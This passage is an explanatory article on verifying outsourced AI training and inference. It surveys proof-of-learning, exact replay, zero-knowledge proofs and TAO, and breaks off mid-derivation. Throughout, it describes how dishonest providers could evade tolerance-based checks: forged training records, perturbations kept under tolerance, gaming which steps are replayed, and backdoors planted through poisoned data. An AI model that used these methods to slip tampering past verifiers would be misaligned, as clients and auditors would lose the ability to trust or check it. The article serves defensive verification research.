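# Tampering with outsourced AI training and inference inside the numerical tolerance of verification checks

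## What a dishonest provider could change, and why checks must tolerate small errors

In outsourced machine learning, a client pays another company to train an AI model, run it, or both, on that company's hardware. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine how it behaves. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to the client's own data, and inference is using the trained model to answer requests. The client sees only the data that goes in and the answers that come out.

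Since about 2021, researchers have proposed to close that gap with checks that recompute part of the work and compare the result with what the provider recorded. Two computers correctly running the same model seldom produce exactly the same numbers, so the checks have to accept differences up to some limit, called the tolerance. A dishonest provider who knows the tolerance can try to keep the differences caused by tampering within it.

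Suppose an insurer wants a language model to sort claims. It pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a base model on 100,000 old claims with the correct decisions, and specifies the base model and the number of passes over the data. The weights are the provider's trade secret, so the insurer never receives them. Instead, it sends each new claim to the provider's machines and gets a recommendation back. The insurer can inspect neither the training nor the inference. Checking the training alone would not help it much, because, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, a provider can fine-tune faithfully and still misbehave when it serves the model.

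### The kinds of misconduct

The simplest fraud is to do less work than the client paid for. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a client pays for three passes over 100,000 samples and the provider makes one pass over 50,000, a sixth of the work. The resulting model passes rough testing but does worse on unusual cases. Dong, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *VeriDL*, an early scheme for verifying outsourced training, noted that a server can raise its profit by stopping training early, and that a software bug or a dropped connection can also leave a model unfinished.

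A provider can also start from a weaker base model than the one the client chose, or switch to a smaller one partway through. Or it can do all the work but corrupt the content, by adding poisoned examples to the training data or editing the weights directly. The usual aim is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. The insurer's model might judge every ordinary claim correctly but approve any claim that includes a certain odd phrase, and a tester who does not know the phrase is unlikely to find it. Jin and colleagues imagine an employee who slips poisoned examples into the training set and deletes them after training.

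At inference, the provider can serve the plain base model in place of the fine-tuned one, or a distilled copy (a smaller model that imitates the original). It can skip the model for some requests and return a stored answer, or alter answers to steer the client's decisions. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), which presents a verification protocol for neural networks, also lists undeclared quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits), early exit (stopping before the last layers) and changes to a model's intermediate values. In its example of the last, a provider manipulates the internal vectors behind an advertising system so that the ads go to irrelevant products.

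Most evidence from real services concerns providers serving the wrong model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint test, which infers a model's identity from its answers. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues stress that a mismatch does not establish intent. Obscure resellers are also a poor guide to how large cloud companies behave. The evidence for poisoned weights and altered intermediate values comes from attacks that researchers ran against their own systems.

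Cheating to save money affects the computation very differently from sabotage. A provider can save money only by leaving out computation, which is hard to hide. Skipping training steps alters the weights that all later steps start from, and using a smaller model changes the intermediate values from the first layer on. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit that examined only answers, in which swapping the base model produced a deviation score of 0.53, compared with 0.04 for a slight, honest change to the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words.

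A dishonest provider can make cheating harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, describe "mixed routing", in which a reseller sends some requests to the advertised model and the rest to a substitute. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies low rates of substitution as the hard and economically relevant case, since the provider saves money while most answers still come from the advertised model. If a verifier recomputes answers, however, substituting less often only lowers the chance that a substituted answer is checked, and doesn't reduce the discrepancy in the ones that are.

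A provider that wants one fraudulent claim approved can do all the contracted work, saving nothing, and still sabotage the result with a small, well-placed change to the computation. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for verifying outsourced training, tests shortcuts such as dropped batches and stale updates separately from attacks that alter selected predictions but barely change average benchmark scores.

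Of the ways a provider could save money, undeclared low precision most resembles honest noise because it also introduces rounding error, only coarser than the contract allows. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* could distinguish endpoints with different declared precisions perfectly for one model but only weakly for another. Those endpoints also belonged to different providers, so something other than precision may have distinguished them.

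### Commit, replay, compare

A provider could in principle prove mathematically that it ran the right computation, but such proofs are still far too slow for large models. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 minutes of extra work for a single token, roughly one word, from a model with 13 billion weights. The practical alternative is to redo part of the computation. AFTUNE, Jin and colleagues' own system, follows the same sequence of steps as most such schemes.

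Before it signs any contract, the provider publishes a cryptographic hash of the base model, which is a short string computed from the model's weights. Changing one bit of the weights changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly construct different weights with the same string. The hash therefore commits the provider to one exact set of weights without revealing them.

During training, the provider divides the work into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few consecutive training steps, and stores the state at the edges of every block. This state includes the activations (the intermediate values passed from one layer to the next), the gradients (which pass backwards through the network and determine how each weight should change), the weights, and the training algorithm's running totals. The provider hashes all of these and sends the hashes to the client. The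 procedure for inference is the same, but with activations only.

The client chooses which blocks to examine only after the provider has committed. A verifier loads the stored starting state of a chosen block, confirms that it matches its hash, and runs the block again. In AFTUNE the verifier is a trusted enclave, an isolated region of a processor on the provider's own premises. The hardware signs a statement of which software the enclave is running, so the client can trust its verdict without seeing the weights. Su and colleagues instead use a committee and assume that most of its members are honest. In both cases, the verifier compares its result with the recorded one and accepts the block if the two differ by no more than the tolerance.

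Checking one block proves little about its neighbours, but consecutive blocks share recorded values. The recorded output of one group of layers is the recorded input of the next, and the weights at the end of one stretch of training steps are the weights at the start of the next. These links lead back to the published hash of the base model and the client's own data, which the provider could not choose freely.

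A matching hash shows that the record has not changed since the provider committed to it, but only the replay tests whether the record was true in the first place. The verifier cannot shorten this test by hashing its own result and comparing hashes, because one differing digit among millions of numbers would produce an unrelated hash. The step that tests the provider's honesty must therefore tolerate small numerical differences.

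These schemes assume that the provider controls every machine and program outside the enclave and knows the rules of the check, including the tolerance. They also assume that it cannot forge hashes, change a commitment after sending it, predict which blocks the client will pick, or corrupt the enclave or most of the committee. Under these assumptions, the verifier can catch much of the misconduct without judging small errors. Jin and colleagues observe that a poisoned dataset no longer matches the hash of the client's copy, and that a substitute model with a different architecture has weight tables of the wrong size. A substitute of the same size would still not match the published hash of the base model. The remaining threat is a provider that starts from the right weights and data but records a slightly wrong result. To catch this, the verifier has to know how large the error in an honest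 result can be.

### Why honest machines disagree

Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a limited number of significant digits. After every addition, the hardware rounds the result to the nearest number it can store, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI systems. The next number after 1 that bfloat16 can store is 1.0078125, so a machine must round any result between the two to one or the other. The halfway point is about 1.0039.

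- If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is past the halfway point, and the machine stores 1.0078125.
- If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it gets 1.0016 and rounds back to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, and it rounds back to 1 again.

The true sum is 1.0043, so both answers are wrong, though neither machine has cheated. In float32, the standard 32-bit format, both orders give the same result here. That is due as much to luck as to precision, since another of their examples, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, gives different results in the two orders even in float32, though only in the last binary digits.

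The usual measure of a format's precision is its unit roundoff, the largest relative error that a single rounding can introduce. *Half Precision Arithmetic fp16 Versus bfloat16* (2018) lists it as 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ for float32 and 3.91 × 10⁻³ for bfloat16, about 65,000 times as coarse. The difference comes from a deliberate trade. As *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic* (2020) explains, bfloat16 keeps the exponent of float32, and with it the same enormous range, and cuts the significant digits from 24 bits to 8, on the view that neural networks depend more on range than on digits. In the standard model of rounding, which Yao and colleagues adopt, each basic operation returns the true result multiplied by (1 + δ), where δ is at most the unit roundoff *u* in size:

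|δ| ≤ *u*

Each entry in the output of a language model's layer is typically a sum of thousands of products, and every step of the calculation introduces its own rounding error δ.

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, split these long sums into pieces, add the pieces in parallel and combine the partial results. How they split the sums depends on the chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, searched for the fastest way to carry out nine matrix multiplications on three generations of NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40S and H100. The same arrangement was fastest on all three chips in only three of the nine cases. Repeating the search on a single chip changed the result in one case, because the top candidates were nearly equal in speed and their ranking varied between runs.

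The same team then ran seven float32 test cases through NVIDIA's standard library. No case gave identical bits on all three chips. Wherever two chips disagreed, between 88% and 99% of the output entries differed, and the largest difference in each case was between 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ of the output's scale. Yao and colleagues found similarly small errors between GPUs, typically 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per operation, across three quite different models.

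Part of the disagreement is hard to predict even in theory. Recent GPUs contain special units for matrix arithmetic, and manufacturers do not fully document how these units round internally. According to *Floating-point arithmetic*, this makes it very difficult to prove anything about an algorithm's behaviour. Cooper and colleagues add that a nominal float32 multiplication on a modern NVIDIA chip often runs in a reduced format that keeps 10 stored bits of each input's significant digits instead of 23. A client whose contract specifies float32 therefore has to rule out the reduced format separately.

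Verification can add further disagreement if it runs on a different type of chip from the original computation. The AFTUNE experiments trained on NVIDIA GPUs but replayed on Intel processors because the enclaves were there.

Rounding can also change what a model writes, even when no one is tampering. Yuan and colleagues ran four language models under twelve configurations (two types of GPU, two GPU counts, three batch sizes), always choosing the most probable next token, which should make the output repeatable. In bfloat16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve configurations, compared with zero in float32. Two of the bfloat16 runs diverged at a word where the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

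When two words are nearly tied like this, a verifier who sees a different word cannot conclude that anyone tampered, and a provider who wants a different word can get one by altering the computation only slightly.

### Measuring the difference

A verifier who compares two large tables of numbers (tensors) needs some way to say how far apart they are. The most common is the relative L2 error. If *y* is the tensor in the provider's record and *ŷ* is the verifier's recomputed version, then

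relative L2 error = ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖₂ / ‖*y*‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length: square every entry, add the squares and take the root. Jin and colleagues reject a block when this ratio exceeds the tolerance, which depends on the number format.

If a recorded tensor is (3, 4) and the replay gives (3.003, 4.004), the difference is (0.003, 0.004). The recorded tensor has length √(9 + 16) = 5 and the difference has length 0.005, so the relative L2 error is 0.005 / 5 = 0.001. A check would accept this error with a tolerance of 0.01 but reject it with a tolerance of 0.0001.

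Now suppose the replay gives (3, 4.005). The first entry is exactly right and the second is off by 0.005, yet the relative L2 error is again 0.001. In a tensor with millions of entries, the same relative L2 error can come from small errors in all of them or large errors in a few. Su and colleagues give this as a reason to record error sizes at many percentiles of the entries instead of a single distance.

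### The smallest harmful change and the largest honest error

A small difference can do harm because its effect depends on its direction as well as its size. Rounding errors point in many directions, so most of their effects cancel in a large network. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed so that all its parts push the output towards the same mistake. The idea comes from image recognition, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a picture. A provider can add such a change to a model's activations without altering its weights, or make a similar change to the weights.

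The standard tool for finding these changes is projected gradient descent. It starts from no change and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that leads fastest toward the wanted mistake. Whenever the accumulated change exceeds a set size limit, the method pulls it back within the limit. If that limit is the verifier's tolerance, the method tests the check directly. It either finds a harmful change that the verifier would accept or stops making progress. Yao and colleagues and Su and colleagues use it this way. Jin and colleagues instead search for the smallest change that still produces the wrong answer.

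A tolerance works only if it sits above every honest error and below every harmful change. Whether there is room for it is easiest to see on a line that runs from small differences to large ones:

```
               small                                       large

separated      0 ------- E ---- T -------------- H ---------->

overlapping    0 ------- H -------------- E ---- T ---------->

E = largest honest error
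T = tolerance
H = smallest harmful change
```

In the upper case, the verifier can accept every honest provider and reject every harmful change by placing the tolerance in the gap. In the lower case, no placement does both. At the current tolerance, any harmful change between H and T passes. If the verifier moves the tolerance to the left of H, it starts to reject honest providers whose hardware merely rounds differently.

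The largest honest error and the smallest harmful change both depend on the setup. Honest error grows with a coarser number format and with a longer replay. The smallest harmful change depends on what counts as harm, where in the model the provider applies it, and how close the model already was to the wrong answer. Experiments give only a lower bound on the largest honest error, because they test a handful of GPUs and another pair of chips may differ by more. They give only an upper bound on the smallest harmful change, because a better attack program may find a smaller one. Relying on these measurements makes the gap between the two look wider than it is, and so makes the check look more reliable than it is.

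A check can therefore catch every harmful change without rejecting honest work only if the smallest harmful change is larger than the largest honest error. Someone has to measure both for each kind of model, number format and check.

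## 2021 to 2024: Proof-of-learning, its weak distance threshold, and exact replay as the alternative

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed checking a training run by replaying parts of it and accepting any result within a tolerance. Later that year, other researchers forged records that passed, because the tolerance was far larger than the rounding error in honest training and the verifier replayed only a small share of the steps.

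Jia and colleagues intended proof-of-learning for two uses. The owner of a stolen model could show a court the record of its training, which the thief would lack. A company that spreads one training run over many hired machines could check that each machine did its share correctly. The second use is close to outsourced training, but most of the later attacks concern the first.

### How proof-of-learning works

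Training a network is a long chain of small corrections. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples, calculates the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the model's error grows fastest) and moves the weights a little the other way:

*W*ₜ₊₁ = *W*ₜ − η∇*L*ₜ

Here *W*ₜ is the full set of weights after step *t*, *L*ₜ is the loss on that step's batch, and η is the learning rate, which scales the weight update.

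The trainer keeps a log and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, to it every *k* steps. The log also lists the examples in every batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The trainer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that nobody can copy it later and claim to have been first.

1. It checks where training started. Random starting weights must pass a statistical test for the distribution that the trainer named. Weights from an earlier model need a proof-of-learning of their own.
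2. It measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next. For every epoch (one pass over the training data), it picks the *Q* largest moves.
3. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint *W*ₜ, repeats the *k* steps on the logged batches, and obtains its own version of the later one, *W*′ₜ₊ₖ.
4. It accepts the move if *d*(*W*′ₜ₊ₖ, *W*ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ, where *d* is a distance such as the Euclidean one and δ is the tolerance.

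The verifier picks the largest moves because Jia and colleagues foresaw an easy attack. A thief could train a new model briefly, jump to the stolen weights, and continue from there. In the researchers' tests, the jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, so it was the largest move in the record. A verifier who replayed one random step in each epoch would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

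To see how much tolerance honest training needs, Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, for 78,000 steps each. They measured replay error as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. For ResNet-20, the error was 0.001 after replaying a single step and 0.955 after replaying the whole run from its starting weights, so the fully replayed model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. The verifier therefore has to replay short stretches, with a tolerance above the honest error and below the distance between independently trained models.

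For single steps, that rule allows a tolerance anywhere from a thousandth of the reference distance to nearly all of it. Jia and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, setting the tolerance to the average size of a few training updates. With a tolerance that large, the check can barely distinguish a typical update from no update.

What they promised was that checking a record would cost less than training, and that forging one would cost at least as much. They defined four kinds of forgery, which they called spoofing:

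- **Retraining-based:** the forger reproduces the owner's exact record.
- **Stochastic:** the forger finds a different record that is also valid.
- **Structurally correct:** the record contains steps that training could not have produced, but it passes anyway.
- **Distillation-based:** the forger makes a valid record for a modified copy of the model that performs equally well.

Jia and colleagues made their strongest case against forgers who try to make a valid record. Rounding noise makes it practically impossible to reproduce someone else's run exactly. Running training backwards from the final weights takes at least one gradient calculation per step, and they conjectured, without a proof, that it never takes less computation than training forwards. They were less sure about invalid records. They conceded that a forger who knew *Q* could put *Q* genuine, oversized updates into every epoch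 so that the verifier would check those instead of the forged ones, and they suggested raising *Q* or adding some random checks.

### Forged records that passed

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged records for both of these classifiers and for a third network, trained on ten classes of the larger ImageNet collection. They started from the finished weights and altered training images, too slightly for a person to notice, until the replay error fell within the tolerance. Their first version failed on CIFAR-10, with a replay error of 0.28 of the yardstick, compared with 0.03 for an honest record. Two improved versions succeeded on all three datasets and took less time than honest training, even when the forger used the weakest of four types of GPU and the honest trainer used the strongest. On CIFAR-10, forged records of 1,000 to 6,000 steps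 passed, compared with 78,000 steps of real training.

The successful forgeries also replayed more accurately than the honest records, so any single tolerance that rejected the forgeries would also have rejected the honest trainer.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included all seven of the original researchers, accepted Zhang and colleagues' conclusion but disagreed with their diagnosis. They pointed out that Zhang and colleagues had set the replay interval at 100 steps and, on CIFAR-100, the tolerance at a tenth of the yardstick. The verifier chooses those values, and when Fang and colleagues made both ten times smaller, the CIFAR-100 attack stopped working. Better settings would have been enough if that had been the only attack.

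Fang and colleagues built forgeries that work at any checkpointing interval. Each recorded change in the model's weights is much smaller than the tolerance, and so is the change the verifier gets by replaying it under the logged settings. The two changes therefore cannot differ by more than the tolerance, whatever their directions. In tests on the same two classifiers, with a tolerance of 0.008 of the reference distance and a verifier who replayed everything, the error stayed far below the limit. The forger did no training, and each recorded change took less computation than running one batch through the network. If the verifier tightens the tolerance, the forger can make the changes smaller, while honest records begin to fail.

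A second attack exploited the rule for choosing which weight updates to replay. Fang and colleagues assumed a verifier who replays the five largest updates in each epoch, so they included five large, genuine updates per epoch and fabricated the rest. The verifier always selected the genuine five, so it never checked the fabricated updates.

### Why a sound tolerance is hard to set

Zhang and colleagues saw larger replay errors early in training, before the model stabilized, which contradicts Jia and colleagues' assumption that rounding noise behaves the same way at every step. Fang and colleagues add that the noise also depends on the hardware and software. A single fixed tolerance has to cover the noisiest honest step, so it is too loose for the rest.

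Fang and colleagues therefore asked whether each step has its own best tolerance. They proved that, under mild conditions, there is a smallest tolerance that still accepts a chosen share of honest replays, say 99%, and a largest tolerance that accepts no more than a chosen share of forgeries. If the second is below the first, no tolerance meets both demands. The proofs don't give a way to calculate these two tolerances. Doing so would require an accurate model of how noise arises in training, and they regard building one as an open problem.

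Capping the tolerance at the distance between independently trained models helps little, because a tolerance well below that distance can still permit enormous changes to a model's weights. Two ResNet-20 models trained with the same data and settings but different random choices ended up 71.5 apart, while the weight vector of such a model has a length of only about 55.5.

Replaying a subset of steps is as good as replaying all of them only if an invalid step anywhere in the record guarantees an invalid step in the subset. Selecting steps by how far they move the weights does not, alone, guarantee this, and nobody knows how to find a small subset that does. If the verifier selects steps at random after the provider has committed to its record, the provider cannot predict which steps will be checked, but the verifier will catch a rare invalid step only some of the time.

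Fang and colleagues did find a partial repair, which is to scale the tolerance to the update. If *g* is the recorded move and *g*′ the replayed one, the verifier accepts when

‖*g* − *g*′‖ < α · min(‖*g*‖, ‖*g*′‖)

With α = 1, this rule rejected every forgery known at the time, because the tolerance shrinks with the size of the move. But two moves of equal length can still point almost 60 degrees apart and pass, which leaves a provider plenty of room to steer the training.

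Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, tried to end the cycle of schemes and breaks by modelling honest and forged records formally. In their model, an honest step is the output of the training algorithm plus noise of limited size. They make two assumptions about forgers:

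- A forger knows no cheaper way to reach the stolen model without using the stolen model itself.
- Finding data that produce a chosen update costs more than running the training step.

The remaining attacks either manipulate the training algorithm or fabricate the data. Chang and colleagues prove that if a forger manipulates the algorithm, the recorded path of the weights carries less information about the training data than an honest path does. Fabricating the data produces a path that leads back to data unlike the real data.

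Their test uses that difference instead of a distance threshold. The verifier builds a small set of artificial images that would push a model along the recorded path, trains new models on those images, and measures their accuracy. The claimant whose record yields the most accurate models wins. Chang and colleagues tried this on three networks and both CIFAR datasets, against seven forged records. With the largest sets of artificial images, the honest record always beat the best forgery, by 7% to 41%. With smaller sets, it sometimes lost badly. In one case, its models were only 0.54 times as accurate as those from the best forgery.

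The method settles disputes between rival claimants, but a client who hires one provider has no second record to compare. A provider who did nearly all the training honestly would also leave a training path full of information about the right data.

### Forging a history and sabotaging a model

In the forgeries by Zhang and Fang and their colleagues, the record ends at weights that somebody else trained honestly, so the model is sound even though the forger lies about where it came from. A dishonest provider in outsourced training, by contrast, did train the model, but wants the client to accept weights that the agreed training would not have produced.

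Some of the published tricks are useless to such a provider. The client supplies the data and can fix the learning rate in the contract, so altered images and strange settings would fail a comparison with the contract before any replay began. But sabotage is easier than forgery in one respect, because it may require only a slight shift in the weights rather than the whole path from a random start to a finished model. Fang and colleagues note that, under a loose tolerance, a recorded update can point in a different direction from the one the verifier computes and lead to new final weights.

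Their experiments did not test whether a provider could plant a backdoor this way. Experiments in June 2026 examined that question, using longer replay intervals. The earlier experiments did show that the check could miss the complete absence of training, which gives little reason to trust it to notice a slight corruption.

### Making two GPUs agree exactly

If a replay reproduced the recorded weights bit for bit, the verifier could compare hashes and would need no tolerance. Jia and colleagues considered hashing the weights but rejected this because of rounding. Software settings that force deterministic operations don't solve the problem. In Jia and colleagues' test on ResNet-20, such settings reduced the error of a whole-run replay from 0.955 of the yardstick to 0.569, and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

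Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, encountered the same obstacle across different types of GPU. ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7% depending on which of three NVIDIA chips trained it, even with identical software, random seed and deterministic settings. To solve this, they have the provider record how it rounded.

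The provider and the verifier both calculate in float64, a format with more than twice as many significant digits as float32, and round the result of each operation, such as a layer, to float32. The two GPUs' results differ only in the low-order float64 digits, so rounding usually gives the same float32 number. But when a result is almost exactly halfway between two float32 numbers, a tiny difference can make one machine round up and the other round down. The provider therefore logs which way it rounded, and the verifier rounds the same way.

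A decimal example, in which both sides round to three places, shows why the verifier should not copy every decision.

- The provider gets 0.1234999 and rounds down to 0.123. The verifier gets 0.1235001 and would round up to 0.124. Following the log, it rounds down, and both continue from 0.123.
- The provider gets 0.1230001 and rounds down to 0.123. The verifier gets 0.1229999, which would round up to 0.123 without any help. If it copied "down" here, it would get 0.122 and create a disagreement.

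The provider therefore logs a direction only when its result is far enough from the nearest number it can store. Setting that distance requires a limit on how much any two GPUs can disagree about one operation, so honest error still has to be measured. Underestimating that error makes an honest provider's hash fail to match, which raises a false alarm, whereas overestimating it in a distance check lets cheating through.

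Because the provider writes the log, a dishonest provider also has a little room to tamper. A verifier can limit this by following the logged rounding direction only where its own result is so close to the halfway point that honest machines might round either way. In those few places, the provider could still choose between two neighbouring float32 numbers. Proof-of-learning left far more room, since a provider could alter every weight at every checkpoint.

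When training can be reproduced exactly, both parties can store hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, where each hash is computed from the two below it and a single root hash covers the whole run. If the roots match, the audit is over. If they differ, the parties follow the differing branch down to the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge can then rerun only the training steps just before that checkpoint to find out which party is wrong. A provider who doesn't reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

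Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical float32 weights on all three types of GPU, for full training and for fine-tuning. They used ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, and the language model GPT-2, with 117 million. They estimated that proof-of-learning would need over 140 times as much storage to compare weights at every step, and would still leave some error.

The main drawback is that the verifier repeats the entire training run, in float64. The scheme is "optimistic" in that the client orders a replay only when it suspects something, and a well-made backdoor would not arouse suspicion. A client worried about backdoors would therefore have to order replays without waiting for a sign of trouble. The scheme also needs to scale further to handle its motivating example, a start-up that fine-tunes a Llama model with 70 billion weights, about 600 times as many as GPT-2.

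### Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

With a zero-knowledge proof, the client doesn't need to replay the computation. The provider produces a short mathematical proof that it carried out a stated computation correctly, which anyone can check quickly without seeing the weights. Such systems generally replace floating point with whole numbers, whose sums are the same in any order, so rounding disputes don't arise. *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation* (Ray and El Jazmi, 2025) applies this approach to back-propagation, the part of training that calculates gradients. The provider's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation, while the verifier's grows only with the logarithm of that size.

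The difficulty is how long proving takes the provider. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite about 15 minutes per training step for Kaizen, a 2024 system, on the image classifier VGG-11. At that rate, a run of 78,000 steps would take more than two years to prove. Newer systems are faster partly because they prove less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Liang and colleagues do not prove the training at all. The provider commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the provider proves the committed model's score on them.

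| System | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step of VGG-11 | About 15 minutes | – |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 16.8 s at rank 8, 31.2 s at rank 16 | 7.6 ms |
| zkLLMPoT | Main operations in scoring a finished model on 512 tokens | 41–59 s at 1.1–1.5 billion weights, 131 s at 13 billion | Under 0.5 s |

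At 16.8 seconds a step, proving a LoRA run of 10,000 steps takes about two days, which a client with a valuable model might well pay for. A single combined proof for all 10,000 steps takes 132 milliseconds to check. If the proved statement includes the agreed data and starting weights, a provider cannot insert a small corrupt update, because a proof for a wrong step does not verify.

The proof from Liang and colleagues instead establishes that a particular set of weights achieves a particular score, however the provider obtained them. A backdoored model would pass any test whose texts lack the trigger. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with its weights converted to whole numbers. If the provider serves the floating-point original, someone still has to decide how closely the two should agree.

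A third approach is to run the entire job inside an enclave on trusted hardware. The client relies on the chip's signed statement instead of replaying the job or comparing results, so rounding doesn't matter. The job runs somewhat slower, even on chips with built-in support such as NVIDIA's H100, but the provider avoids the enormous extra computation of a cryptographic proof.

In exchange, the client has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of a chip in the provider's possession. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one GPU can destroy the guarantee entirely, because they can use the key to sign false statements. Cryptographic proofs avoid this risk because they don't rely on such a key. AFTUNE saves money by using its enclave only for replay, so it needs a tolerance again.

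### Random choices a provider can rig

Training involves many random choices, such as the order of the examples. In the exact replay that Srivastava and colleagues describe, the provider reports its random choices and the verifier reuses them. This lets the verifier confirm that the provider used those choices, but not that they were random.

*Verifiable Dropout* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier attacks that exploit this freedom. In one, the attacker can slow down training or induce behaviour of their choosing by reordering the batches, without changing the data. Another targets dropout, a common technique that switches off a random selection of activations at each training step. An attacker who chooses which activations to switch off can bias what the model learns, and if the client notices something odd, the provider can blame chance.

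Lee and colleagues remove that excuse by making the provider derive each selection from a seed that the client can check. The provider signs a description of the model, training step, batch and layer, along with a fresh number from the client, and calculates the seed from the signature. The seed determines which activations to switch off. A zero-knowledge proof certifies that the provider applied that selection, without revealing the activations. In three tests, they swapped the seed, misstated the dropout rate and altered an activation, and verification failed each time.

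These tests did not cover a gap in the prototype. It uses an ordinary digital signature (Ed25519) instead of the standard tool, a verifiable random function, which permits only one valid output for each input. The holder of an Ed25519 key can produce several valid signatures for the same message, so a dishonest provider could generate a few seeds and keep the one it preferred.

The method is also slow. Proving dropout for 128 to 2,048 numbers took from several seconds to tens of seconds, and one layer of a large language model can produce millions of numbers at each step. Lee and colleagues suggest proving only a random sample of layers and steps. A client with the resources for exact replay can instead choose the random seed itself and write it into the contract, which takes less computation. Any other seed would then produce different weights and a different hash.

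### Bad data that the client declared

Exact replay shows only that training followed the specification, so it doesn't catch poison in the specification itself. Suppose the insurer bought its 100,000 old claims from a broker, who planted examples in which a certain odd phrase always leads to approval. The hash of the training data matches the insurer's own copy because that copy is also poisoned. The provider trains faithfully, which puts the backdoor into the weights, and the verifier reproduces it bit for bit. The same happens if the insurer specifies a base model in which the maker has hidden a backdoor.

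A proof of training or a trusted chip would certify the same model, since both confirm only that the provider ran the declared computation. The insurer would have to inspect the claims or test the finished model for hidden behaviour to catch the broker.

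## October 2025: Activation perturbations within rounding-error bounds

Exact replay needs no tolerance, but the verifier has to repeat the whole job in a slower number format. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks*, kept the tolerance and made it much finer. Proof-of-learning set one limit for a whole stretch of training, but their system sets one for each operator, an elementary step such as a matrix product or a softmax (which turns a list of scores into probabilities). They released it in October 2025 as NAO and presented it at the EuroSys conference in April 2026 as TAO.

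Published hashes fix the model's weights and the order of its operators, and the client knows its own input. A dishonest provider can therefore tamper only with an operator's output, by adding a small amount to it before the next operator uses it. Whether this activation perturbation can change the model's answer depends on how tight the limits on rounding error are. Yao and colleagues compared limits from worst-case rounding theory, from a probabilistic version of that theory, and from measurements on real GPUs.

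TAO is designed for models with public weights, because a verifier must be able to rerun any part of the model. The insurer's provider keeps its weights secret, so it would have to show them to an authorised auditor.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operator

When the provider answers a request, it publishes a hash that covers the model, the input, the output and details of its hardware. Anyone who doubts the answer has a limited time to rerun the request and object. If nobody does, the answer becomes final, even if it is false.

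A verifier whose rerun differs by more than the measured thresholds can open a dispute:

1. The provider divides the model into consecutive slices and publishes hashes of the values that enter and leave each slice.
2. The verifier reruns the slices and names the earliest one whose output breaks its thresholds. In doing so, it accepts everything before that slice.
3. The two parties divide that slice in the same way, and continue until a single operator remains.

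The test models each had between 1,000 and 5,000 operators. A dispute took 11 to 13 rounds with two slices per round, and about three rounds with twelve or more. The verifier's computation in a dispute was between 0.39 and 1.24 times that of running the model once.

By the end, both sides agree on the disputed operator's inputs. If any entry of the provider's output lies outside the theoretical rounding bound, the provider loses. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operator and votes on whether the output meets the tighter, measured thresholds.

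The final decision in this procedure takes little compute, but the procedure checks each operator separately. A provider that stays within the limit at every operator will not lose a dispute, even if its small changes together alter the final answer.

### Rounding bounds for a sum

Most of the work in a neural network consists of long sums. Suppose a computer adds the numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ one at a time, and let *ŝ*ₖ be its running total after *k* of them. Each addition introduces a relative error δₖ, which is at most the unit roundoff *u* in size:

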